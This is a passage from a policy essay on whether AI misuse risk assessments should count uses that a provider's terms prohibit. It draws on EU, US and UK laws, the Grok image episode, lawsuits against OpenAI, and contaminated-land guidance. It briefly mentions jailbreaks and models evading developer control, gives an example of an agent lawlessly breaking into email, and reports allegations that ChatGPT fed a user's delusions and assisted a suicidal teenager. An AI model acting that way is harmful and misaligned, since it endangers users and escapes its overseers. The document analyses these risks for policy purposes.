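- manipulation of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions

For both weapons and cyberattacks, the code includes cases where a model significantly lowers "the barriers to entry for malicious actors". A signatory must therefore include people seeking a chemical weapon in its assessment, even though its terms forbid that use.

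The signatory must also develop scenarios for each risk, describing how the model might lead to the harm. Under the code, the signatory decides how many scenarios to develop and how detailed to make them. In one scenario, the chatbot might refuse this man, who then finds a jailbreak on a forum, gets a partial answer, and tries to buy ingredients and turn that answer into a working weapon. The signatory uses these scenarios to estimate the risk, which it can express as a number, a range or a word such as "moderate".

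The factors in the code include how many malicious actors there might be, how capable they are, what motivates them, and how vulnerable the model is to people who deliberately remove its guardrails. When the signatory tests the model, its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the misusers in the relevant scenario. For example, an afternoon of testing by one employee would not be enough for a scenario involving a team of professional hackers.

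The tests must also reflect the systems in which people are likely to use the model. These include systems the signatory is planning or considering, and systems it knows already use similar models, unless it can rule out the same use of its own. Suppose a developer intends to offer its new model only as a chatbot, but knows that other companies have built coding agents on comparable models. Unless it can rule out such an agent, it should test the model with equivalent tools. The spying campaign that Anthropic discovered in 2025 shows why this matters, because the group used a coding agent that could carry out parts of the attack.

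The code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking as an example of such pressure. The signatory's report to the regulator must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. The signatory must then leave a safety margin that allows for people getting round, disabling or subverting the safeguards.

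The code treats breaches of the terms as evidence. It lists eleven optional methods for signatories to consider when monitoring a model after release, and one is to collect information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and the incidents that follow. If the letter-writing company were a signatory, it could count the users who broke its ban on impersonation and try to find out what happened to the people who received the letters.

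The code also covers unlawful acts that no user requested. It includes "lawlessness" among the tendencies it treats as possible sources of risk, meaning that a model acts without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in its position would have. A small example would be an agent that breaks into a customer's email after a shopkeeper asked it to send a polite reminder.

These requirements apply only to systemic risks. Apart from the four that every signatory must assess, a risk qualifies only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the chain of companies that build on the model. Much ordinary misuse could fail that test. For example, fake bank letters may cost victims a great deal in total, but many older, weaker models can write them, so a signatory could argue that the risk isn't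 specific to its new model.

Gardhouse and colleagues see a different weakness in the code's safeguards. They think the safeguards work best against a single harmful request, such as a question about how to make an illegal weapon, and less well when someone divides a harmful task into steps that look innocent, or takes over another person's AI adviser and uses it to steer that person's decisions over many conversations. Under the code, companies are supposed to look for malicious users, but these users try to avoid detection, so even careful reviews before and after release may miss them.

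### What California and New York count

California and New York have also passed laws on the most capable models, but these laws focus on disasters. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", and to publish summaries of those assessments when they release a new model.

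SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

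SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk applies whether or not the developer's terms forbid the use. It covers someone seeking a chemical weapon if the possible attack is large enough. But because the threshold applies to a single incident, the definition excludes many smaller harms, even when they add up. For example, fraudsters who act separately and steal £10,000 each would not amount to a catastrophe under SB 53, whether there were 400 or 400,000 of them.

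Under the statute, a developer also doesn't have to count the risk from information that a model provides if the information is already publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. This is a form of marginal risk. If a chatbot repeats a page from a chemistry textbook, the user could have read the textbook instead. However, a model can collect facts from thirty sources, correct the mistakes and arrange everything in order. Each fact is public, but the finished plan may not be available elsewhere in similar form, so the exclusion probably should not cover it.

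SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Here the law does limit what the assessment must cover, but it is unusual in excluding a use because it is lawful. If a federal agency used a model in a lawful operation that killed more than 50 people, the developer would not have to count that risk, while an unlawful operation with the same result could still count. The exclusion may make sense in a state law, since California has little power over what the federal government lawfully does. An assessor who wanted to know how much harm the model could do would still have to include those deaths.

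New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally addressed human misusers more explicitly. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 concerned "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Harm by an "intervening human actor", such as a terrorist who uses someone else's model, would count as the result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

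The New York bill set a stricter test of foreseeability than the AI Act does. European providers have to consider misuse that "may" result from foreseeable behaviour, whereas the bill required misuse to be a "probable consequence". Hardly anyone with access to a chatbot tries to make a nerve agent, so a developer could have argued that such an attempt was foreseeable but not probable. A court might have resisted that argument, because the bill's drafters were clearly worried about that kind of attack.

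Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The passage about intervening actors may not have survived those amendments, so the 2025 bill is not a reliable source for current New York law on this point. The passage is still a useful example of how a legislature can require developers to consider human misusers while limiting which of their acts count.

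### Laws that begin with illegal use

Some laws on online platforms require an assessment to cover a use because it is illegal.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires providers of services on which users share content with one another to carry out an "illegal content risk assessment". They must assess how likely users are to come across illegal content, how likely people are to use the service to commit or assist priority offences, which include fraud and the sexual abuse of children, and how severe the resulting harm could be. They must also assess the effects of any significant change to the service's design or operation before making it.

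A British platform's risk assessment is meant to consider how much crime happens on the platform despite the law and the platform's terms. A platform that left out fraud because it is illegal would misunderstand that purpose. A ban in its terms wouldn't justify the omission either, since nearly every platform forbids crime.

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act places a similar duty on very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the systemic risks that arise from the design of their services and from how people use them. These risks include the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, gender-based violence and damage to children's wellbeing. Some of the harms other than illegal content can come from lawful material. Providers must repeat the assessment every year and before introducing any feature likely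 to have a critical impact on the risks.

Article 34 also sensibly requires a platform to consider how its terms and conditions, *and their enforcement*, influence each risk. The letter-writing company should do the same with its own bans.

An assessment that starts from what is illegal can miss lawful harm, such as the cruel joke on the widower. The provider must also first decide what is illegal, which may depend on the country, the victim's age or whether somebody consented. The Digital Services Act partly avoids the problem by including other kinds of harm. Both laws govern services, so a developer that supplies a model but runs no platform may have no duty under either.

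### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok, a chatbot, to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok was made by xAI, which belonged to the same corporate group as X, and it could edit images and post the results publicly under the original photograph. Many of the women did not know this was happening until they saw the pictures, some of which showed children.

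*The New York Times* estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, scaled up from a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The group's estimate is higher partly because it covers two more days and includes men and children as well as women.

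Both estimates include images regardless of whether they were illegal. A fake picture of a real woman in a bikini may be a crime in one country and lawful in another, and a few of the pictures may have shown people who had agreed to them. Even without determining whether each of the 3 million pictures was legal, an assessor can see that they were likely to harm many people.

xAI's acceptable use policy already forbade users to depict people's likenesses in a pornographic manner. An assessor who counted only permitted uses could therefore have left out most of the worst images. She could not have excused this by saying that the misuse was hard to predict. Earlier "nudify" apps had done the same thing to photographs of women and girls for years, and many of Grok's users simply asked for what they wanted, without any jailbreak. Even on the narrowest reading of "reasonably foreseeable", this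 was ordinary behaviour that a provider could have expected.

X's first public response focused on users. On 3 January 2026 Elon Musk, who controls both companies, wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X's safety team repeated this and said it removes illegal content, suspends accounts and works with law enforcement. The threat of punishment probably deters some people, but the punishment comes only after someone has made the image, and the number of images suggests that many users were not deterred.

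The companies then restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers on 9 January, and a few days later announced technical measures to stop Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. These steps addressed misuse that the terms already prohibited. An assessment before release could have estimated how many more of these images each step would prevent than the policy alone.

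Regulators asked whether X had made such an assessment. On 12 January the British regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, partly to examine whether X had assessed the risk of people in the UK seeing illegal content, and whether it had updated that assessment before making significant changes to the service. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act to examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of introducing Grok's features in the EU, and whether it had sent the Commission a special risk assessment before introducing them. Both regulators treated the users' misconduct as something X should have considered in advance, though opening an investigation does not establish that X broke either law.

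The laws on AI models would probably have been less useful. An image editor for the general public is not obviously a high-risk system, so the AI Act's duty on foreseeable misuse might not have covered it even if that duty had been in force. SB 53 would not count the images as a catastrophe, because they did not kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident.

The Code of Practice comes closer to fitting the case. xAI agreed in 2025 to sign its safety and security chapter, which includes child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among the examples that signatories must draw on when they list possible risks. But neither is among the four risks that every signatory must assess. xAI could have argued that the risk was not systemic because the images needed no advanced capabilities, as cruder tools could already make them. The older platform laws fit the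 case better because they concern what people do with a service, whether or not its technology is new.

### The EU ban on intimate imagery

Elcano noted that non-consensual intimate images and AI-generated child sexual abuse material were missing from the AI Act. The Act did require labels on deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people or events, but Elcano considered this weak protection. Users can get round the labels with simple technical methods, and a label that stays on is little comfort to a woman whose colleagues have seen such a picture.

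The Digital Omnibus has since added two prohibitions to the Act, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the new prohibitions concern AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes the first category as sexual deepfakes.

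Under Article 9, a provider evaluates a risk, reduces it and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under a ban of this kind, however, the provider cannot justify the practice by arguing that the harm is small compared with the product's benefits.

The provider of a general image editor will still have to find out how often its safeguards fail, because people will keep requesting these pictures after 2 December. If it expects a million such requests a year and its filter stops 99% of them, 10,000 will get through. An assessor who left out these requests because the law now forbids the pictures would report none of those failures.

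## Whether breaking the terms shifts responsibility to the user

The laws on foreseeable misuse cover only some AI systems, and a developer they don't cover may think it unfair to count what rule-breakers do. The letter-writing company's first assessor could defend her £100,000 estimate by saying that the fraudsters promised not to impersonate anyone, broke that promise, and should answer for the consequences themselves.

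### The argument for leaving prohibited uses out

Her argument runs as follows:

1. The user accepted terms that forbid this use.
2. The harm came from the user's free choice to do it anyway.
3. Someone who freely does what they agreed not to do is responsible for the harm, and the developer is not.
4. A misuse risk assessment should cover only harm for which the developer is responsible.
5. The assessment should therefore leave this use out.

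Much of this matches how people ordinarily assign blame. If a man rents a van, signs an agreement not to use it for crime, and drives it to a burglary, few people would blame the rental company or expect it to forecast burglaries.

A developer that counts all the harm done by rule-breakers also has a reason to make its product worse for everybody else. Suppose the letter-writing company could stop the fraud by checking every customer's identity, at a cost to each of £5 in time and trouble. With a million customers, the checks would cost about £5 million and prevent £4 million of fraud. In other products, the harm to ordinary users is harder to value in money. A chatbot that refuses to discuss lethal doses will frustrate nurses, and one that won't discuss suicide at all may turn away someone who has nobody else to talk to.

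Another worry is that holding developers liable would reward people who break the terms. Someone who lies to a chatbot to get round its safeguards, and then sues over the answer, is in effect asking honest customers to accept higher prices and stricter filters because of his lie. Users would also have less reason to take care if developers always paid damages.

These are good reasons to think hard about which safeguards to adopt and who should receive compensation, but weaker reasons to leave the fraud out of the estimate. The company needs the £4 million fraud estimate to tell that the identity checks aren't worth their cost, and including that figure doesn't compensate the fraudsters.

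### People who never agreed to the terms

A pensioner who receives a fake bank letter has no contract with the letter-writing company, and other victims are in the same position. Suzanne Adams, for example, did not accept whatever terms her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, accepted when he opened his ChatGPT account. In August 2025 he killed her and then himself. Lawyers for both estates have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including the belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the suit over Soelberg's death continue alongside the state suit over Adams's. The judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death by encouraging harm to others is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's by encouraging self-harm.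 He did not rule on whether either claim is true.

The first assessor could reply that the argument doesn't depend on the victim's consent. The burgled householders didn't sign the van rental agreement either, and the rental company still owes them nothing. That is a fair reply, but it makes the agreement much less important. If the company would owe the householders nothing even without the agreement, the case for excusing the company rests on the burglar's free choice.

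Terms of use may not bind children who accept them, since California law lets minors cancel many of their contracts. A Hawaii parent relies on this in a proposed class action against OpenAI, filed on 13 October 2026. El Cronista's *If you used ChatGPT before turning 18* reports that she argues the company's terms are void for anyone who accepted them as a minor. She alleges that her 12-year-old daughter told ChatGPT her age when asked, and that the chatbot kept responding although the minimum age is 13.

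The next day eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, chiefly over what it had told the public about safety. They argue that the risks to teenagers were foreseeable (Outlook India, *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*). OpenAI bars children under 13 and requires a parent's consent for users aged 13 to 17 (TechCentral.ie). But the states allege that it collected children's data without taking appropriate steps to find out whether users were children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also criticise the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. A company that rates an app as suitable for 13-year-olds must expect some of them to use it. The Florida Attorney General, who had sued in June, alleges that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in that state alone.

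The states still have to prove these allegations. OpenAI says it has built protections for younger users. In January 2026 it introduced a system that estimates users' ages and applies extra safeguards to those it classifies as minors, and in August it released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. A spokesman quoted in Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) conceded that no system is perfect.

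A provider can fairly say that a child who enters a false year of birth has deceived it, and that her parents should have been paying attention. Both points may reduce the provider's blame, but they don't change how many eleven-year-olds have accounts. If the provider of the companion chatbot can estimate users' ages, it can try to count these children.

### What the terms ask of users

Adults who accept the terms take on responsibilities beyond following the rules on use. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the consumer terms of six services as of 6 November 2025: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. Two people separately coded each service's terms against 59 questions from an EU consumer's perspective, then resolved their differences with an adjudicator.

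All six sets of terms made the user solely responsible for inputs and outputs, and liable for them, particularly if a third party complained. No provider accepted liability for either. All six also let the provider suspend or close the account of a user who broke the rules, but none gave clear criteria for which breach would lead to which penalty.

Making users responsible for what they type is fairly easy to defend, and Pandit and colleagues accept that a generous reader could call it fair. Making them responsible for outputs is harder to defend, because the provider trains the model, adds its own instructions to the user's message, and can change the service without notice. They found no guidance in the terms on how a user could control outputs. A user who wanted to learn which requests produce forbidden answers would have to experiment, but five of the six providers (all but Google) expressly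 prohibited jailbreaking and reverse engineering in their terms.

Pandit and colleagues conclude that some of these clauses may be unfair under EU consumer law. The test is whether a term is contrary to good faith and creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Their conclusion is an argument for regulators to investigate, not a court's finding. They left out advertising and documents outside the contract, where users might have found more guidance, and several of the companies have since updated their terms or policies. Still, these clauses are poor evidence of who is responsible for an output, because each provider wrote them in its own favour.

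Many users will not have seen the clauses. Pandit and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people do not read such terms, partly because they are long and confusing. Courts often hold people to contracts they didn't read, and the usual argument for this is that online business would be very difficult otherwise. This may settle a dispute between the provider and its customer, but it doesn't help an assessor predict what the customer will do, because a ban can't deter someone who doesn't know it exists. He might be deterred if the provider closed his account or if he heard of it closing someone else's, so the assessor needs to know how often the provider closes accounts.

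### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The best-known attempt to use a breach of terms as a defence is OpenAI's in the case of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025, aged sixteen. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Carrier Management, 2025).

Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that Adam began using the chatbot for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon discussing suicidal thoughts with it. His parents allege that it gave him detailed instructions, and that OpenAI put profit before child safety and failed to warn parents about known dangers. Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide* reports that they also allege the chatbot discouraged him from seeking help and assisted with a suicide note.

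OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death. It attributed the harm, at least in part, to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The company cited its ban on using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm, its rule that under-18s need a parent's consent, and a clause telling users not to treat the output as their only source of information. It also said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and had told the chatbot that people he asked for help ignored him.

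Besides citing its terms, OpenAI argues that Adam worked to get around its safeguards. The company's lawyers said that the model had pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past its warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The family also accuses the company of releasing its GPT-4o model despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

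OpenAI's answer claims both that Adam broke the terms and that his use was unforeseeable, but the evidence for one claim can weaken the other. A company that forbids people to use its chatbot for self-harm has presumably considered that some will try. If the model referred him to help more than 100 times, OpenAI had also prepared it for users in his position. News' *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man* (2025) reports that in August 2025, after his death, OpenAI acknowledged that safety training may weaken over long conversations, so a chatbot that first refers someone to a helpline may later fail to do so. This statement does not establish what the company knew while he was alive. OpenAI could reply that it foresaw suicidal users in general but not one who would keep disguising what he wanted. That might show that it took reasonable care, though it is predictable that some people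 will hide their intentions.

The case also makes it harder to rely on the user's free choice. A sixteen-year-old in a mental health crisis may not choose as freely as a fraudster who spends months planning his letters. Even a person who freely chooses to break the law doesn't always bear all the responsibility. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. They chose to speed, but the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station as well, because it should have foreseen that its contest would encourage reckless driving.

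A developer could answer that the station started the race, whereas the developer's terms tell people not to do the dangerous thing. That difference is important, but Edelson's reply, in effect, is that ChatGPT's design encouraged what the terms prohibited. To decide between these arguments, a court would need evidence about the design, not just the wording of the terms.

*Raine* is now one of several coordinated cases in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) dates the coordination hearing to 30 January 2026, and the court ordered twelve cases to proceed together that February. Four more suits, filed in October, were expected to join them. In November, Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* still listed *Raine* among the lawsuits OpenAI faces.

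### Misuse as a defence in product liability

Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product, often without proof that the manufacturer was careless. Whether it covers chatbots is uncertain. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the coordinated cases, and that a court that agreed could prevent the plaintiffs from relying on these rules. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against another chatbot company, the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific features of its design.

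Where these rules apply, courts generally ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen the user's misuse. If so, the manufacturer may have to pay damages even if its instructions forbade what the user did. The rule varies from place to place.

Under California's standard jury instruction, the manufacturer must prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable", and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. If the misuse was foreseeable, the jury can still reduce the award by the user's share of the fault.

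Indiana law protects sellers more. By statute, a seller has a defence if misuse it could not reasonably have expected was a cause of the injury, even if it was not the only cause. In *Campbell Hausfeld v. Johnson* (2018), a man sued after a disc on his hand-held grinder broke apart and injured his face. He had ignored several instructions, including one to wear safety glasses. The Indiana Supreme Court held that misuse is a complete defence, and he recovered nothing. On similar facts, a California jury could decide that people often skip the safety glasses, put the damages at $1 million, find the man 40% at fault, and award him $600,000.

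The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the foreseeable behaviour of children. That wording would help the eleven-year-old more than a blackmailer. An injured person's own fault can reduce or remove the compensation, but a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to that person under the directive.

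So a breach of the terms can matter in all three places, but it doesn't settle the case in any of them. The differences between them also create a problem for anyone who wants to assess only the harm for which a developer is responsible. If "responsible" means legally liable, an injury could count in California when an identical one in Indiana would not, and the assessor would have to predict verdicts to know which harms to include.

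### When the developer has been warned

A developer usually knows little about any one user in advance, but *Doe v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in April 2026, concerns a user whom the company had allegedly been told about twice. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* reproduces much of the complaint. The claims below are the plaintiff's allegations.

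The plaintiff's former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur in a severe mental health crisis, used ChatGPT to write clinical-looking psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and clients. In August 2025 OpenAI's automated safety system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account. The next day an employee reviewed the account, decided the deactivation was a mistake, and restored it. In November the plaintiff reported him to OpenAI by name. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised appropriate action, but did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats.

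One of her claims is negligent entrustment, the rule that can make someone liable for giving car keys to an obviously drunk friend. She points out that she had told OpenAI he was breaking its usage policies, and argues that this gave the company good reason to stop him. In *Raine*, by contrast, the company uses a breach of its terms to argue that the user was at fault.

A developer's knowledge about a user also changes the estimate of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 100,000 will go on to threaten somebody, but one in 20 will among those whose accounts an automated system has closed for violent content. Restoring one of those accounts is then 5,000 times as risky as opening an account for a stranger, although both people accepted the same terms. An assessor should therefore count how often staff wrongly restore accounts, as well as how often the automated system misses dangerous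 users.

There are reasonable arguments against holding companies responsible for what they know about users. Automated systems flag many harmless people, including novelists, and a company should be able to correct its mistakes. If it closed an account whenever someone complained, a vindictive former partner could abuse the complaint form. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that, in separate suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI has argued that it should not have psychotherapists' duty to warn the authorities of a patient's credible threats. Holding companies responsible for what they know could also tempt them to monitor less. The plaintiff's claim partly addresses this by covering users whom OpenAI "should have known" were likely to cause harm, but it does not settle how hard a company has to look for them.

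### Predicting harm and assigning blame

The weakest step in the argument for exclusion is the claim that an assessment should cover only harm for which the developer is responsible. A railway forbids people to walk on its tracks, and those who do are often also breaking the law. Its safety staff still need to estimate how many people will be hit and where, so that they know where to put fences. They can forecast those deaths without accepting that the railway is to blame.

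Responsibility can also be divided, as in the jury's 40%, but a death still counts as one death in a risk estimate. An assessor who subtracted 40% of it because the user was 40% at fault would undercount deaths.

A developer might reply that a misuse risk assessment is more than a forecast, because outsiders may read a large total as an admission, and in court it could come close to being one. If the letter-writing company writes down that it expects 400 fraudsters, it gives every victim's lawyer evidence that the fraud was foreseeable. Companies therefore have an incentive to keep the list of uses short, and their lawyers may well advise them to. But this is a reason to be careful about what they put in writing, and the pensioners will lose the same amount whether or not the company lists the fraud. A short list may not protect the company much either, if the court asks what the company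 should have known.

The letter-writing company could record £4.1 million as the expected harm. It could separately record the £4 million for which fraudsters are to blame, how much of that a court might make the company pay, and what harm the company could reasonably prevent. If it decides that identity checks are too much trouble for honest customers, it can give that as its reason for not using them and look for a less burdensome safeguard.

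## How contaminated-land rules treat unauthorised uses

English councils must take trespassers into account when they assess polluted land, but they may ignore some other kinds of rule-breaking. Although the rules they follow have nothing to do with AI, they address the problem of an owner who has forbidden a use that is going to happen anyway.

### Contaminants, pathways and receptors

Part 2A of the Environmental Protection Act 1990 requires councils in England to look for contaminated land in their areas and have it cleaned up. Before it can find a relevant risk, a council must identify a contaminant, a "receptor" (a person or thing the contaminant could harm) and a "pathway" by which the contaminant could reach the receptor. If a child might swallow soil containing arsenic while playing, the arsenic is the contaminant, the child is the receptor and swallowing is the pathway. The council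 then estimates how likely the harm is and how serious it would be, given the current use of the land, because lead that would be dangerous in a vegetable garden may do no harm under a car park.

### Which uses count as current

The phrase "current use" covers more than it seems to. Defra's *Contaminated Land Statutory Guidance* (2012), which the environment department issued and which binds English councils, defines it in paragraph 3.5. Besides whatever people are doing on the land now, it includes:

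- reasonably likely future uses that need no new or amended planning permission
- temporary uses within the existing permission
- likely informal use, such as children playing, "whether authorised by the owners or occupiers, or not"

On farmland, the council considers only the crops and animals that farmers habitually raise there.

A risk assessment for contaminated land must include trespassers if they are likely to enter the site. If the owner of a disused factory puts up a sign forbidding entry, the council still has to consider how many children will enter anyway.

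The council can ignore a future use that needs new planning permission. If the owner hopes to build forty houses, the council does not assess the risk to the families who might live in them, and it need not consider what would happen if the owner built them without permission.

Paragraph 3.7 extends this assumption of compliance to projects that already have permission. For example, if the planners have allowed a car park on condition that the owner first covers the soil with clean material, the council must assume that he will do so. If the planners still have to approve the covering, the council must also assume that they will require an adequate one.

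Under paragraph 3.16, council officials may consider very unlikely situations during the assessment, such as a man who camps at the factory for a year and lives on vegetables he grows there. But they must base their decision on "what is reasonably likely, not what is hypothetically possible".

### Why trespass counts and planning breaches do not

Councils must therefore expect some children to ignore a sign, but must assume that builders will obey planning conditions. This difference in treatment needs another reason, because builders are not always more likely than children to follow rules.

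The best reason for counting trespass by children but not future housing is that housing needs planning permission first. Planners can refuse it or make the developer clean the soil before building, but no official inspects the soil before a child climbs over a wall. Defra lists the planning system among the other ways of dealing with contamination, and tells councils to use Part 2A only where no appropriate alternative exists. If councils assumed that any field might become a housing estate, they would have to demand expensive work on land that may never be built on.

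Building is also slow and conspicuous, so a council has a fair chance of noticing an unauthorised housing estate before anyone moves in. It is less likely to notice a child who gets into a factory for an afternoon.

These reasons support the assumption only where the planning system works. A builder may ignore planning conditions, and the council may fail to enforce them. Paragraph 3.7 does not cover how often this happens.

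The first part of the guidance's definition covers how people are using the land now, and does not require that use to be lawful. Six families already living in caravans at the factory without planning permission therefore appear to count, but another six who might arrive next year, and would also need permission, do not.

### What the older guidance did with fences

England's previous guidance, from 2006, was stricter about planning law. A current use had to be consistent with planning permission or otherwise lawful under planning legislation, so the families in caravans would probably not have counted. The guidance made an exception for informal recreation, whether or not the owner had authorised it, and it too gave the example of children playing. When councils judged how likely such recreation was, they had to give due attention to measures that kept people out. Scotland's 2006 edition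 has nearly the same wording.

The 2012 guidance dropped the sentence about access measures. This probably changed little, because a fence still affects how many people get in.

The Scottish Government's statutory guidance on the regime, *Environmental Protection Act 1990*, adds a further test. A council can find a significant possibility of harm only if there are no "suitable and sufficient risk management arrangements" to prevent it. A sound fence that somebody inspects could presumably qualify. A sign alone would be harder to call sufficient if children were walking past it onto the land.

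### Children at a fenced factory

Suppose the disused factory once made dye and has arsenic in its topsoil. Sixty children live nearby. A toxicologist tells the council that a child who plays there on fewer than 20 days a year faces little danger, but that 100 days a year would be unacceptable. (These figures are invented.)

At first the fence is two metres high and has no gaps. Officers find no litter or worn paths, and they estimate that two children a year will climb over, once or twice each. The council includes these children in its assessment, but their visits fall far short of 20 days, so it does not designate the land as contaminated.

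In April a lorry knocks down a panel, and the owner leaves it on the ground. By June there is a path through the gap, and neighbours report that a dozen children play in the yard most afternoons. If they keep coming, they will pass 100 days within the year, so the council now has good grounds to designate the land.

The soil, the owner's sign and the law of trespass were the same both times, and the children were forbidden to enter. But the broken fence changed how many of them entered and how often.

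An intact fence might not be enough if a single visit were dangerous, for example because the yard contained a pit of hot ash. The council would then have to consider the two children who climb over. Something similar happened at Arnolds Field, a 15-hectare site in Rainham, on the eastern edge of London.

### Arnolds Field

Companies dug sand and gravel at Arnolds Field in the 1960s and then filled the hole with waste. In 1999 and 2000 planners allowed more material on top, first to improve the land for farming and then to create a wood. The developer brought in so much that parts of the site rose up to 3.5 metres above the approved level. Havering, the local council, ordered the removal of the excess, but the company that owned the site went into liquidation in 2006 without removing any. Between 2011 and 2016 other people illegally buried more waste there.

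The waste at Arnold's Field now catches fire by itself, and the smoke blows over houses, a school and a golf club. Sources don't seem to agree on how often this happens. For 2022, *Contaminated Land at Arnold's Field, Launders Lane, Rainham* (Longman and Richardson, 2025), a report by council officers, gives 4 days on which the fire brigade attended. The council's outside adviser gives 36 such days, and *Blowin' In The Wind* (Mills & Reeve, 2025), a law firm's summary of the later court case, gives 64 fires. The officers acknowledge that the reports count fire days differently.

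In 2023 consultants found unsafe levels of arsenic, lead and other substances in the soil. Local Government Lawyer's *London borough appeared “very confused” as to correct approach* quotes a council officer's email arguing that the site did not meet the legal threshold, mainly because there was no complete link between the contaminants and a person, "unless people are trespassing on the site". He later added that the land was neither open to the public nor easy to enter, so he had considered trespassers but expected few. In April 2024 the council decided not to designate the land.

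A residents' group, Clear the Air in Havering, challenged that decision in the High Court. One of its arguments concerned paragraph 3.5 and whether the public was likely to use the site in future. The 2000 permission was for a "community woodland", which people might well visit. A council official said in evidence that nobody could lawfully create the wood without first removing a great deal of waste, so any future visitors would be walking on very different land. That answer relies on planning conditions, as paragraph 3.7 requires, even though enforcement at the site had been failing for two decades.

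On 17 June 2025, Mrs Justice Lieven rejected the residents' argument on paragraph 3.5 as "plainly and obviously wrong", but she quashed the council's decision on other grounds. The council had wrongly treated smoke as a matter for nuisance law alone, when it could also form part of a contaminant linkage under Part 2A. It had also decided too early. Mills & Reeve explain that one air monitor was in the wrong place for the wind, and that a second started operating after most of that year's fires.

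The judgment leaves much about trespassers unsettled, and little other case law exists. In the BBC's *Dump described as 'uncontaminated' to be reviewed*, the residents' lawyer called the judgment the first she knew of on assessment under the contaminated-land guidance.

### How the Havering reports treated trespassers

The council commissioned outside advice in February 2025 and received the final report in July, a month after the judgment. The report, Nathanail (2025), *Part 2A Risk Assessment, Arnold's Field, Launders Lane, London Borough of Havering*, considered the case of an eleven-year-old boy who fell into a small crater while cycling on the site in 2011 and suffered third-degree burns to his foot. The material underground was still smouldering, and Nathanail warned that the same thing could happen to anyone who entered "with or without permission".

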